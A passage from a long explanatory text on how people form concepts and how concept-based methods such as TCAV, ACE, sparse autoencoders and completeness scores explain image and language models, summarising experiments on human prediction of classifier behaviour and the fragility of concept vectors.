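Without an explanation, people mostly assumed that the classifier would label pictures as they would, which Yang and colleagues call *belief projection*. With explanations, they anticipated more of the classifier's errors but also doubted some of its correct answers. Their predictions were still less accurate than a coin toss on the pictures that the classifier got wrong.

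The example pictures seem to have contributed little to this. Across all 15 versions of the experiment, with 631 participants, adding example pictures had no significant effect on people's predictions, whether the classifier was right or wrong. Among the people who saw example pictures, those with helpful ones predicted better than those with randomly chosen ones, but only when the classifier was right. Adding saliency maps helped people anticipate the classifier's errors. Yang and colleagues also derive these maps from Bayesian teaching, by treating pixels as very small examples.

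One likely reason is that the simulated learner was not much like a person. It was a copy of ResNet-50 with a different final layer, so it presumably compared pictures by much the same features as the classifier it was learning about. Four examples might lead such a learner to label a barn "flagpole" without suggesting that label to a person. On images the classifier got wrong, the simulated learner's performance with a set of examples was unrelated to people's performance with the same set.

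The examples helped most when the categories were unfamiliar and the classifier was right. Someone who can't tell a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier can learn the difference from two pictures of each, and will then predict the classifier's answer whenever it is correct. But she has learned about terriers rather than the classifier, so a supervisor who already knows the categories, such as a doctor or an ornithologist, might learn much less from the same pictures.

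### Whether people read variation as generalisation

On Tenenbaum's account, differences among the examples are as informative as similarities. If five pictures share one feature but differ in another, the second feature probably doesn't matter. Romy Müller, a psychologist at Dresden University of Technology, tested whether people apply this reasoning to an AI system that judges danger on railways.

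In the experiment in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025), 33 participants looked at 60 photographs of people near railway tracks. An AI had supposedly classified each scene as dangerous or not dangerous. As an explanation for each decision, participants saw five snippets from other photographs, under a heading that described them as what the AI had seen. They said whether the decision was right, rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100, described what the snippets showed, and gave reasons for their rating.

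The AI was fictitious, and Müller assembled the snippets by hand so that they matched the classified photograph in some respects but not others. The table shows the snippets for a photograph of someone walking on the tracks, and the average ratings across all scenes.

| Match with the photograph | What the five snippets showed | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Same position, same action | People walking on the tracks | 62.8 |
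| Same position, varied actions | People on the tracks, doing different things | 54.8 |
| Same position, same wrong action | People standing on the tracks | 56.6 |
| Varied position, same action | People walking on the tracks, beside them or away from them | 39.9 |
| Clothing only | People in blue jeans | 31.9 |

Snippets of people doing different things on the tracks suggest that the AI responds to anyone on the tracks, as a safety system should. Five snippets of people standing suggest that it responds to people standing on the tracks, but the person in the photograph isn't standing. Müller therefore expected people to rate the AI as highly for varied actions as for an exact match, and higher than for the wrong action. Instead, varied actions scored clearly below the exact match and did not differ significantly from the wrong action (one scored 54.8 and the other 56.6).

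However, participants did pay close attention to the person's position. They rated the AI much lower when the snippets showed the wrong position, and they mentioned position in about nine out of ten descriptions, except when the snippets matched only in clothing. They mentioned the action in fewer than 40% of descriptions when the snippets were not an exact match, so many of them may not have noticed what the people were doing. But Müller had asked for only a word or a short phrase, so participants may well have left out things they noticed.

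Müller also suggests that participants misunderstood what the snippets were for. Their comments on differences among the snippets were nearly always criticisms. If they thought the AI's job was to find similar pictures, they would have preferred the snippets to be as similar as possible. Or they may have liked generalisation up to a point, since even the exact matches showed different people in different clothes. The ratings fit both explanations.

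The participants' judgments may still be defensible, because what a person is doing on the tracks may affect how dangerous the situation is, and an AI is not obviously better for ignoring it. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, therefore added a feature that should not matter at all, the background of the scene. All the photographs came from one railway testing facility, where the backgrounds differed only in appearance.

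This time 59 people rated the simulated AI in 128 trials. For each of four features, either all five example images matched the classified photograph or only two or three did.

| Feature | Average rating when all five images matched | Average rating when the images varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
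| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

The difference for background was not statistically significant. The average could hide two groups with opposite preferences, so Müller and Klausing also looked at each participant separately. Forty of the 59 rated the two kinds of image within five points of each other. Fourteen preferred the same background, and five preferred varied backgrounds.

A repeated background should have made people suspicious. If a quarter of the photographs in a collection share a background, and an AI that ignores backgrounds picks five similar images, all five will have that background about once in a thousand times (0.25⁵). An AI whose picks keep sharing a background is almost certainly using it, and may fail at the next stretch of track. An instruction video had even told participants that example images can be too similar, and that this raises doubts about whether the AI will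 recognise other scenes.

Müller and Klausing found one situation in which people preferred the repeated background. When the person's distance from the tracks varied but the action stayed the same, participants rated the AI higher if the background also stayed the same. This is worrying, because an AI that keeps the background constant but not the distance has probably learned a shortcut. Participants may have felt that the AI should at least get something right. They may also have expected the AI to explain itself as a person would, by keeping irrelevant details constant so that the important difference stands out.

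Müller and Klausing suggest that people were generally indifferent because they answered an easier question than the one they were asked. They may have considered whether each feature matters for danger instead of how well the AI had done its job. The background doesn't matter for danger, so they ignored it without considering whether the AI had ignored it too.

Simulating the AI let Müller and Klausing change the background without changing the distance, direction or action, which would hardly ever be possible with a real network's output. The repeated backgrounds were also identical, which made the repetition easier to spot than in most real cases. A real network might rely on sunny weather or rural scenery, and its example images would never show the same place twice. People who overlook an identical background will probably also overlook shared weather or scenery, though train drivers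 or AI engineers might do better than the volunteers in these studies.

Ratings are harder to interpret because they measure approval rather than understanding. In the 2025 study, exact matches for a scene that the AI called dangerous got an average of 90.8 from people who agreed with the decision and 40.7 from people who didn't, which means that much of the rating had nothing to do with the snippets. A participant could also have realised that the AI was using the background and still given it 80 points because the decision was correct. To test whether she had realised this, the researchers would have to show her the same trespasser in front of a different background and ask what the AI would decide. Because the AI was simulated, they would have no answer to compare with hers unless they made one up.

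## Concepts as parts of explanations of the world

Müller and Klausing think their participants ignored the repeated backgrounds because scenery is irrelevant to danger on a railway. The participants already knew that trains run along tracks and cannot stop quickly, so a person's distance from the tracks matters and the trees behind her do not. They did not get this knowledge from the example images. According to the *theory view* of concepts, people need beliefs like these whenever they group things, because resemblance alone does not determine which things belong together.

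### Which features count

Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued for this view in *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985). Rule, prototype and exemplar accounts all begin with a list of features, and Murphy and Medin asked where the list comes from. Any two things have endlessly many features in common. A plum and a lawnmower, for example, both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, and also less than 10,001. If they differ on ten sensible features, such as colour and use, adding 990 weight limits that both meet would make them match on 99% of the features. This wouldn't make them alike, so people must choose features by some means other than counting matches.

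Murphy and Medin proposed that people use background theories to choose features. A theory here is a set of beliefs, usually about causes, that connects concepts. Asplin (1998) explains in *Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects* that a theory need not be explicit or even conscious. Asplin also describes a 1988 study by Medin and Edward Shoben in which people still regarded a straightened banana as a banana but saw a straightened boomerang as a stick. Both are normally curved, but the curve probably matters more in a boomerang because people believe it makes the boomerang fly as it does, whereas a banana's curve explains nothing important about it.

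Theories also let people classify things that match no stored description. If a guest at a party jumps into the swimming pool fully dressed, the other guests may conclude that he is drunk because drunkenness would explain what he did, even though few of them would list "jumps into pools fully dressed" as a feature of drunk people.

Someone who prefers exemplars could reply that people learn from feedback how much weight to give each feature, as the ALCOVE model does. That works in experiments where the experimenter has already chosen three or four features, but a person who had to find the relevant features among thousands would need an enormous number of examples. Neural networks do learn roughly this way, from enormous numbers of examples, and can give a feature a large weight without any belief about why it matters.

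The theory view has a weakness too. It does not specify exactly what a theory contains or how people apply it, so it makes far fewer numerical predictions than the generalized context model.

### Categories that serve a goal

Some categories would be hard to explain by resemblance, whichever visible features were compared. In 1983 Lawrence Barsalou described *ad hoc categories*, which people make up to serve a goal. Shea gives the example of things to sell at a garage sale, which someone might start to think about when moving house. Another is things to save from a fire, such as children, pets, photo albums and jewellery. These have little in common except that someone would hate to lose them and can get them out of the house.

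Goal-based categories still have better and worse examples. Barsalou (1985) found that the best examples tend to be those closest to an ideal, which can be far from the average. The ideal food for a diet has no calories, although most foods that dieters eat have some. A prototype calculated as an average would therefore be the wrong summary of such a category.

A model concept may similarly make sense only in relation to the model's task. Suppose a delivery robot's network produces similar activations for image patches showing stairs, puddles and dogs on long leads. A person might see no pattern in these patches until she learned what the network was for, and then immediately think of obstacles. But she could be wrong. The network might be responding to the dark area at the bottom of each patch, and knowing the robot's task would make her less likely to look for that.

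### The raccoon that looks like a skunk

In a 1989 study, Frank Keil tested what children do when a theory and an appearance lead to different answers. JoVE's teaching video *Categories and Inductive Inferences* retells one of his stories, in which a raccoon becomes black with a white stripe and receives implanted glands that make it smell like a skunk. The children had to say whether it was a raccoon or a skunk. In a similar story about an artifact, someone turned a tire into a shoe.

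Keil scored the answers from 1 (the thing had become something else) to 3 (it was still what it had been). The table gives his average scores, which Asplin estimated from Keil's graphs.

| School year | Average age | Animals and other biological kinds | Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | 5 years 8 months | 1.75 | 1.4 |
| Second grade | 7 years 6 months | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Fourth grade | 9 years 9 months | 2.8 | 1.3 |

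Children of all ages mostly agreed that the tire was now a shoe. The youngest tended to say that the raccoon was now a skunk, but the oldest nearly always said it was still a raccoon. Keil concluded that children come to rely less on how an animal looks and more on what they know about biology.

Asplin repeated the experiment with 15 seven-year-olds, 15 ten-year-olds and 15 adults and found the same trend but much lower scores. For familiar animals and plants, the averages were 1.02, 1.35 and 1.78, so even the adults often said that the animal had changed. The interview style may partly explain the lower scores. Keil's interviewers knew the hypotheses and challenged the children's answers, sometimes by telling them what kind of babies the animal had, while Asplin's interviewer did not know the hypotheses and followed a script. Keil's questions may have made the children think harder or led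 them to the expected answer.

Asplin's participants gave higher scores when they predicted what kind of babies the animal would have (1.48, 1.73 and 2.27). At least eight people consistently said that an animal had become the new kind but would have babies of the old kind. They evidently had a theory about inheritance but did not use it to decide what to call the animal. Participants also answered similarly about animals that few of them could have known, such as the hoatzin, a bird that climbs trees. This suggests that they relied on a general belief about living things rather than on remembered facts about raccoons.

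An exemplar account could include parentage as a heavily weighted feature. But it would then need to explain why parentage matters so much for classifying raccoons and not at all for classifying shoes, which is Murphy and Medin's original question.

### Reading a theory into a model's concept

An image classifier given a photograph of Keil's altered raccoon would presumably label it "skunk", which would be reasonable because it has only the pixels. A problem arises when a person reads a concept's name in an explanation and assumes that the model also has the beliefs she associates with the name.

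Suppose a classifier flags a mole, and the explanation given is that the mole has an irregular border. A dermatologist knows that melanomas often have irregular borders because they grow unevenly, so she might expect the classifier to disregard a jagged edge caused by a scratch. But a network that has learned only that jagged outlines tend to go with the label "malignant" has no basis for treating the scratch differently. "Irregular border" may accurately describe what the network responds to in nearly all its training photographs, so the dermatologist would discover the difference only from a photograph in which something other than uneven growth had made the border irregular.

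A model trained on medical text as well as photographs might have learned something about how melanomas grow. But the name of a concept is not evidence that the model has, and someone would have to test it on scratched moles to find out.

### How explaining changes what people learn

People also look for reasons when they learn a new category, and asking them for a reason affects what they find. In 2010 Joseph Jay Williams and Tania Lombrozo published three experiments in which people studied pictures of two kinds of alien robot. An obvious difference in body shape distinguished most of the robots, and a less obvious difference in their feet distinguished all of them. Some participants had to explain why each robot belonged to its kind, while others described the robots, thought aloud or studied them as they liked. Those who explained were more likely to discover the rule about feet, but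 those who described the robots remembered the details of individual ones better.

Williams and Lombrozo suggested that people who explain something try to fit it into a pattern that covers as many cases as possible. This helps if such a pattern exists. In 2013 they and Bob Rehder reported two further experiments, one on artifacts and one on people, in which the obvious patterns had exceptions. Participants who explained learned less well in these experiments because they extended the patterns to cases that did not fit.

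A person who tries to explain each of a classifier's answers may make the same mistake. In the earlier example of 1,000 photographs of moles, the classifier got 30 of the 100 moles on dark skin wrong. Someone looking for one reason that covers all its answers could easily treat those 30 as noise. It might help to describe a few of the errors in detail before trying to explain them. Describing robots improved people's memory for individual robots, but those experiments did not test whether it helps with a classifier's errors.

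Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023), in *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, apply this research to explanations of AI systems. They propose judging an explanation by what its reader learns, and note that explanations that help people learn do not always satisfy them. They also cite the 2013 experiments as a warning, because models can rely on accidental correlations in their training data, the kind of pattern that misleads people who explain. Their position paper reports no experiment, so it gives reasons for the approach but no evidence that it works.

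### What an explanation can teach someone without intuitions

The dermatologist's beliefs about melanoma may lead her to expect too much of a classifier, but she also needs them to notice when it is wrong. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) try to prove that such beliefs are indispensable. They distinguish three things a person might understand. The *task decision boundary* is the function f that gives the correct label f(X) for each instance X. The *model decision boundary* is the function g that gives the model's label g(X). The *model error* z(X) is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they agree. Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 papers with user studies, and every quantitative measure of understanding they know of concerns one of these three.

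They use "intuitions" for whatever a person knows or believes about the task, whether or not it is true. Their argument has two parts.

1. If a person has not seen the model's label, an explanation derived from the model can help her predict it. The explanation depends on g, and so does the label.
2. If she has seen the label, an explanation derived only from the model cannot tell her anything more about the correct label or about whether the model is wrong. Given the instance and the model, the explanation is statistically independent of the correct label.

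The second part assumes that the model's label is the best it can give. A person without intuitions is then most accurate when she accepts every label, so she and the model together cannot be more accurate than the model alone.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who understands no human language and has to sort texts by topic. A model labels a text "sports", and the explanation highlights the word "basketball". The alien can learn that the model associates this string of characters with the label "sports" and use that to predict the model's next label, but it cannot tell whether the text is about sports.

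A confidence score is not a counterexample, because the alien could see that a label with a score of 55% is more doubtful than one with 99% only if it knew that labels with a score of 55% are wrong nearly half the time. Someone can find that out only by comparing the scores with correct labels, so the information would not come from the model alone. Chen and colleagues recommend including information of this kind, such as how accurate the model is when it relies on a particular word.

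Photographs of zebras are different because most people already know the correct label and can see when the model is wrong without an explanation. Explanations could be more useful for spotting errors when people know something about the task but not the answer, as in judging whether a hotel review is fake. Chen and colleagues describe two kinds of intuition that help, one about which features should matter (*relevance*) and one about how a feature should affect the answer (*mechanism*). The theories Murphy and Medin describe give people much the same knowledge.

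These intuitions can be wrong. Chen and colleagues first use the word "Chicago" as an example of something people know should not count towards calling a review fake, but later explain why it was a useful clue in one dataset. The fake reviews were all about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a review tend to leave out specific details such as the neighbourhood. Someone who trusted her intuition that the word was irrelevant would have rejected a good prediction.

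Their experiment tested how intuitions affect people's willingness to agree with a model. They asked 242 people online to use a person's age and education to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant saw eight profiles, each with a prediction and a highlight on the feature that had supposedly mattered most. The researchers had made up the predictions and explanations. For 106 of the participants, they replaced "age" and "education" with "feature A" and "feature B", so these participants could make little use of intuition. This group agreed with 70.64% of the predictions, compared with 54.32% for the other 136 participants.

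The lower figure is less surprising given the profiles and predictions used. The profiles were either young people with master's degrees or people in their late forties who had left education after middle school, and half of the predictions contradicted the idea that education matters more than age. Someone who held that idea and ignored the model would have agreed with 50% of the predictions.

A second comparison concerned the 70 participants who said beforehand that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. The table shows how often they agreed with the predictions.

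| Prediction for a young person with a master's degree | Highlighted feature | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| High income | Education | 90.71% |
| High income | Age | 83.57% |
| Low income | Age | 25.00% |
| Low income | Education | 22.14% |

Each row also includes the matching profile of an older person with little education, for whom the prediction was the opposite. The first two rows differ only in the explanation, so the explanation probably caused the drop of 7 points. Being young is a poor reason to predict a high income, and some participants noticed this, but most still accepted the prediction. Whether a prediction matched their expectations made a difference of about 64 points. A supervisor who behaved like this would seldom object when a model gave a plausible answer for a bad reason.

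Chen and colleagues say that the experiment does not directly test their theorems. The invented profiles had no true incomes, so the experiment measured agreement rather than accuracy and cannot show whether intuitions made people better at finding errors.

### Whether "concept" names one kind of thing

The experiments in this and the earlier sections suggest that people use rules, typical features, remembered cases and theories. In *Doing without Concepts* (2009), the philosopher Edouard Machery argued that psychologists should therefore stop using the word "concept". *The Explanatory Role of Concepts* (Taylor and Vosgerau, 2019) explains his reasoning. Machery holds that a scientific term should pick out a *natural kind*, a class whose members share many properties because of a common cause. Gold is a natural kind because its atomic structure explains why all samples behave alike. But a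 person may have a prototype of cats, memories of particular cats and a theory of cats. He argues that these store different information and work in different ways, so learning how one works would reveal little about the other two.

Daniel Weiskopf accepts that there are several kinds of representation but thinks they have enough in common to be worth studying together. People can combine all of them into new thoughts, draw inferences from them, and store and retrieve them with the same memory processes. Shea can also keep the word "concept", because in his view only a thinker's conceptions, the information stored with a concept, are of several kinds. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, had already proposed a similar view, in which a concept has no internal structure but is linked to several types of structure.

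Taylor and Vosgerau doubt that either side can win by showing that psychology does or doesn't need the word "concept" in its explanations, because the two sides disagree about what psychology should explain. For example, a prototype may be enough to explain why someone quickly recognised a cat, but explaining how her prototype and her theory of cats contribute to the same line of thought may require a term that covers both.

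The variety that Machery points to matters more than the choice of word for the argument that models should be explained in concepts. That argument's first premise was that people think by grouping similar instances. People do group things, whatever psychologists call the result, but Barsalou's categories and Keil's raccoon suggest that similarity is often not the reason. The replies to Machery also do not show that every concept stores the same kind of information. The premise therefore gives little guidance about what an explanation in concepts should contain.

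For the zebra photograph, the user could see a picture of a typical zebra, pictures of several different zebras, or a statement that the network answers "zebra" only when it detects both stripes and a horse-like body. Either set of pictures could help her predict the label of another zebra photograph, but she would need the statement to know whether the network would call a striped sofa a zebra.

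## Finding concepts inside a trained model

To find out whether a network relies on stripes when it answers "zebra", researchers have to find a pattern in its activations that goes with stripes, then test whether that pattern affects the answer. They can start from photographs that people have labelled "striped", or they can group unlabelled data by the activations it produces and name the groups afterwards. With either method, they can give a pattern the wrong name.

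### Starting from labelled examples

Kim and colleagues call their method testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). An analyst collects photographs that show a concept, such as 30 pictures of striped things, and a second set of random photographs. She runs both sets through the network and treats each photograph's activations in one layer as the coordinates of a point. Then she trains a *linear classifier*, a simple program that looks for a flat boundary between the two sets of points. The concept activation vector is the boundary's *normal*, an arrow at right angles to it that points towards the striped photographs.

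So far she knows only that striped photographs produce different activations from other photographs. To find out whether the difference matters for zebras, she takes a zebra photograph, moves its activations a tiny step along the vector, and checks whether the score for "zebra" rises. In mathematical terms, she calculates

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

where f(x) is the list of activations for photograph x, h computes the zebra score from them, ∇h lists how fast that score changes with each activation, and v is the vector. Suppose the layer has only two activations and v is (0.8, 0.6). If the rates of change for one photograph are 2 and −1, S is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, so the zebra score rises along the vector. If they are −1 and 1 for another photograph, S is −0.2 and the score falls.

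The *TCAV score* is the share of a class's photographs for which S is positive. If the zebra score rises for 84 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.84. Only the sign of S counts, so 84 large effects and 84 tiny ones give the same TCAV score.

A score of 0.84 means little by itself. If all 100 photographs had the same rates of change, every vector would score exactly 0 or 1, even one from random photographs. Kim and colleagues therefore keep only vectors that give consistent results. They typically do 500 runs, each with new random photographs, and test whether the scores differ from 0.5. In one layer of GoogleNet, an image classifier, "dotted" got a high score for zebras but failed this test.

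The analyst can also replace the random photographs with pictures of dots and meshes, so that the vector separates stripes from other textures. According to the review by Yeh and colleagues, this comparison is better for finding out which of several concepts matters most than for finding out whether any of them matters.

Kim and colleagues found that "red" mattered when networks classified fire engines, and "female" when they classified aprons, although the networks had learned neither concept as a class. They also tested a model that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, a sign of more advanced disease had a fairly high score, and the model did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2. A doctor who saw the result said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight.

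To check TCAV scores, Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. In some training sets the caption always matched the picture, and in others it was often a random word. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, which showed roughly how much each one relied on the picture. The TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely followed these results. But the method might do less well on ordinary photographs, because stripes are much harder to separate from a zebra than a caption is from a cucumber.

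### Letting the network sort image patches

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of, so an analyst who never thinks of jerseys will not discover that they matter for basketball. Ghorbani and colleagues tried to remove this limit with ACE (automated concept-based explanation).

ACE takes about 50 photographs of one class and cuts each into segments at three levels of detail (15, 50 and 80 segments), to catch textures, parts and whole objects. It enlarges every segment to the size of a normal input, runs it through the network, and groups segments with similar activations. It then discards segments that fit poorly into their group and calculates a TCAV score for each remaining group. For police vans, the most important groups included tyres and the police logo, while the asphalt under the van did not matter.

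Ghorbani and colleagues wanted these groups to meet three conditions. Each example should be *meaningful* on its own (a patch of fur, for example, rather than a single pixel). The examples should be *coherent*, meaning that they look like each other and unlike examples of other concepts. The concept should be *important*, meaning that the network needs it to classify the photographs correctly.

They tested the first two conditions on people. Thirty participants saw six images at a time and picked the one that didn't belong. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's groups and 97% for concepts people had labelled by hand. In a second test, participants saw four segments from one group and four random segments from the same class, and picked the group as more meaningful 95.6% of the time. They then described it in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym.

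People evidently saw that the segments belonged together, but they agreed much less about what the segments had in common. For one group of segments, 19 participants wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". These two answers lead to different predictions about how the network would treat a photograph of someone seen from behind, and the test cannot show which prediction is right.

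ACE also discards rare concepts by design. If only one police van in the images is on grass, there are too few grass segments to form a group, so ACE drops them. This keeps the groups coherent, but a supervisor looking for unusual failures might want to see those segments.

### Sparse autoencoders

Large language models respond to far more things than anyone could label or cut out of photographs. *Sparse autoencoders* search for concepts on a larger scale. They assume that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

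A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few parts. Given a list of activations a, it computes a strength z_i for each of many learned features, usually far more features than there are activations, and rebuilds the list as

â = b + Σ z_i d_i,

where d_i is the direction that belongs to feature i and b is a constant. Training rewards it for making â close to a while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. Each text then activates only a small number of features. A person or a language model looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a name.

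In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons in a very small language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for Hebrew text and DNA sequences. A year later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic researchers extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers turned it up, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

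Results in 2025 were less encouraging. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' requests, but a linear classifier trained on the activations did better, and the team said it would give this line of research lower priority. In *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which compared ways of detecting concepts in language models, subtracting average activations worked better than sparse autoencoders. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data from different random starting points, and only about 30% of the features matched. If the features were simply the model's own concepts, the starting point should matter much less.

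Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues argued the same year that these failures concern using sparse autoencoders to detect concepts people already have in mind. Someone with a known concept can collect labelled examples and train a classifier instead, but a sparse autoencoder may still be useful to someone who does not know what to look for. That seems a fair reading of the results, though a feature found this way needs as much checking as one of ACE's groups.

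### Whether the concepts are enough

A list of concepts with high scores may still leave out most of what the model uses. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the completeness score to measure what is missing. They reduce each input to its concept scores, which record how closely its activations line up with each concept's vector. Then they train a small network to turn these scores back into activations and let the rest of the original model classify the result. The *completeness* of a set of concepts is

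η = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_model − A_chance),

where A_concepts is the best accuracy obtainable from the concept scores, A_model is the accuracy of the original model, and A_chance is the accuracy of random guessing. If a model with two classes is right 90% of the time and the concept scores allow 80%, completeness is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

The coin-flip model from the beginning computes the XOR of m random bits, which is 1 if the number of 1s is odd. All m bits together have a completeness of 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, and any m − 1 of them have 0 / 0.5 = 0.

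TCAV can miss these concepts because it checks only whether a small step in one direction raises the score. In a smooth version of the XOR model, raising the first bit increases the score for "odd" when the other bits have an even total and lowers it when they have an odd total. Each case covers half of the inputs with an odd total. The TCAV score is therefore 0.5, which Kim and colleagues treat as no effect, even though the output depends on the first bit for every input.

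Yeh and colleagues measure a concept's importance by how much it adds to completeness, averaged over every order in which the concepts could join the set. If the concepts are three bits and the output is their XOR, only the last bit to join adds anything. Each bit comes last in a third of the orders, so each has an importance of 1/3.

A set of concepts can be complete and still make no sense to people. In a layer with 500 activations, the scores along 500 random directions are normally enough to reconstruct all the activations, so meaningless directions could be complete. The method therefore also rewards concepts that lie close to a consistent set of image patches and far from other concepts. Yeh and colleagues point out that a complete set that makes no sense may still be informative, because the model may be relying on things that are hard to explain.

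Completeness also compares overall accuracy rather than individual answers. Two classifiers that are each 80% accurate on two classes can disagree on up to 40% of photographs if they make their mistakes on different ones. A person who relied on a "complete" description could therefore still often mispredict the model's answers.

Researchers test sparse autoencoders in a similar way, by running the model on the rebuilt activations and measuring how much worse its predictions get. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. The model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the features had left out something that mattered.

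### The same concept from two sets of photographs

If a vector stands for "chair", it should not depend much on which photographs of chairs the analyst used. Vikram Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*. They took one network, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, and looked for concepts in it using two sets of labelled photographs, called probe datasets. The ADE20k set had 19,733 photographs and the Pascal set had 10,103. For each of 32 concepts common enough in both, they computed one vector from each dataset and compared the two.

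The table shows four of the concepts. The middle columns give the AUC, which is the chance that a vector ranks a random photograph with the concept above a random one without it. Guessing gives 50%. The last column gives the *cosine similarity* of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

| Concept | AUC, ADE20k | AUC, Pascal | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
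| Ceiling | 96.6% | 93.0% | 0.267 |
| Person | 92.2% | 92.1% | 0.253 |
| Chair | 90.5% | 89.6% | 0.034 |
| Rock | 92.6% | 82.8% | −0.024 |
| Mean of all 32 | 92.0% | 88.1% | 0.087 |

Both "chair" vectors are good at finding chairs in their own photographs, but they point in nearly unrelated directions. The paper reports the average cosine similarity between paired vectors as 0.078 in its text and 0.087 in its table. The 32 values in its appendix have a mean of 0.0875 and a median of 0.078, so the table is right about the mean and the text probably reports the median. With either figure, a typical pair is about 85 degrees apart.

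The layer has 512 activations, and two random directions in a space of that size usually have a cosine between about -0.04 and 0.04. An average of 0.087 over 32 pairs is therefore higher than chance would produce. The vectors are slightly similar, but not nearly enough for an analyst to treat them as the same concept.

Other methods were just as sensitive to the choice of photographs. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a simple formula that predicted the network's answers from the concepts in each picture. For "corn field", the leading concepts were field, plant, sky and streetlight with photographs from ADE20k, and tyre, sky, dog, water and signboard with photographs from Pascal. They also used a method that names individual neurons after the concepts they respond to. About half of 123 neurons (60 in the paper's text, 69 in its appendix) got very different names from the two datasets. One was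 named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

Differences between the photographs probably explain much of this. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe photographs that resemble the ones the model was trained on, but acknowledge that few large collections have concept labels. They tested TCAV on only one network, so the vectors might agree better in other networks.

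### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining that a network labeled a room a bathroom because it has a toilet suggests that the network detected the toilet first. Ramaswamy and colleagues reasoned that this is plausible only if toilets are at least as easy to learn as bathrooms. They trained linear classifiers to detect each concept from the activations of a standard image network and scored them with average precision, adjusted to make scores for rare and common concepts comparable. A score of 100% would mean the classifier ranked every photograph with the concept above every photograph without it.

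The median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scene classes. For bird photographs, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than all five concepts that one method used to explain it, which ranged from 9.6% for screen door to 39.9% for toilet. The method is probably picking concepts that tend to occur in bathrooms, whether or not the network uses them to recognise bathrooms.

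The comparison somewhat favors the scene classes. The scene network was trained on them directly, while each concept was detected by a linear classifier on activations that another network had learned for a different purpose. Using activations from a scene network made no significant difference, but that network had not been trained on the concepts either. A low score for toilets shows that a flat boundary in the activations detects them poorly, and a concept activation vector is the normal of such a boundary. The network may still be able to detect toilets in some other way.

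### Why good vectors can disagree

A linear classifier separates two sets of points, but the direction that best separates them may not be the direction in which the concept moves them. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) argue that this is a basic flaw in the usual way of computing concept activation vectors.

Suppose a layer has two activations, and stripes raise the first by 1 but don't change the second. The true direction of stripes is (1, 0). In one collection of photographs, brightness varies a lot and raises both activations equally. A classifier for stripes can cancel out brightness by subtracting the second activation from the first, so its vector points along (1, −1). In another collection, the amount of grass varies a lot, and grass raises the first activation and lowers the second by the same amount. Adding the activations cancels out grass, so the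 classifier's vector points along (1, 1). Both classifiers detect stripes well, even though their vectors are at right angles.

They can also lead to opposite conclusions about the model. If the zebra score rises by 1 for each unit of the first activation and by 2 for each unit of the second, it falls along (1, −1) and rises along (1, 1). An analyst using the first collection would conclude that stripes lower the zebra score.

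Pahde and colleagues propose a simpler vector, the average activations of examples with the concept minus the average activations of examples without it. In the example, this gives (1, 0) for both collections if brightness and grass are equally common in striped and unstriped photographs. They tested it on images to which they could add a concept themselves, such as a timestamp on pictures of skin, so that they could find the concept's true direction by comparing activations with and without it. The difference of averages was closer to the true direction than the classifier's vector was in all 13 convolutional layers of one network, for all three kinds of image they tried. The classifier's vector separated the examples better, as expected.

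This could explain part of the disagreement between ADE20k and Pascal, although Pahde and colleagues used other images. It would not explain all of it, because if most of the people in one collection are asleep on beds, the difference of averages for "person" will also include beds.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem by separating the concept from its surroundings. The system gets a list of likely attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears", and uses a second model to find and outline each attribute in the photographs. It keeps only attributes that appear often enough and cover enough of the object, then subtracts averages to get a vector for each. It also reports how closely each vector lines up with other examples of the attribute and with the direction that raises the class score. The comparison with other examples would catch a vector that has little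 to do with floppy ears, but it might miss one that responds to both floppy ears and brown fur if the examples nearly always show both.

### What else a vector contains

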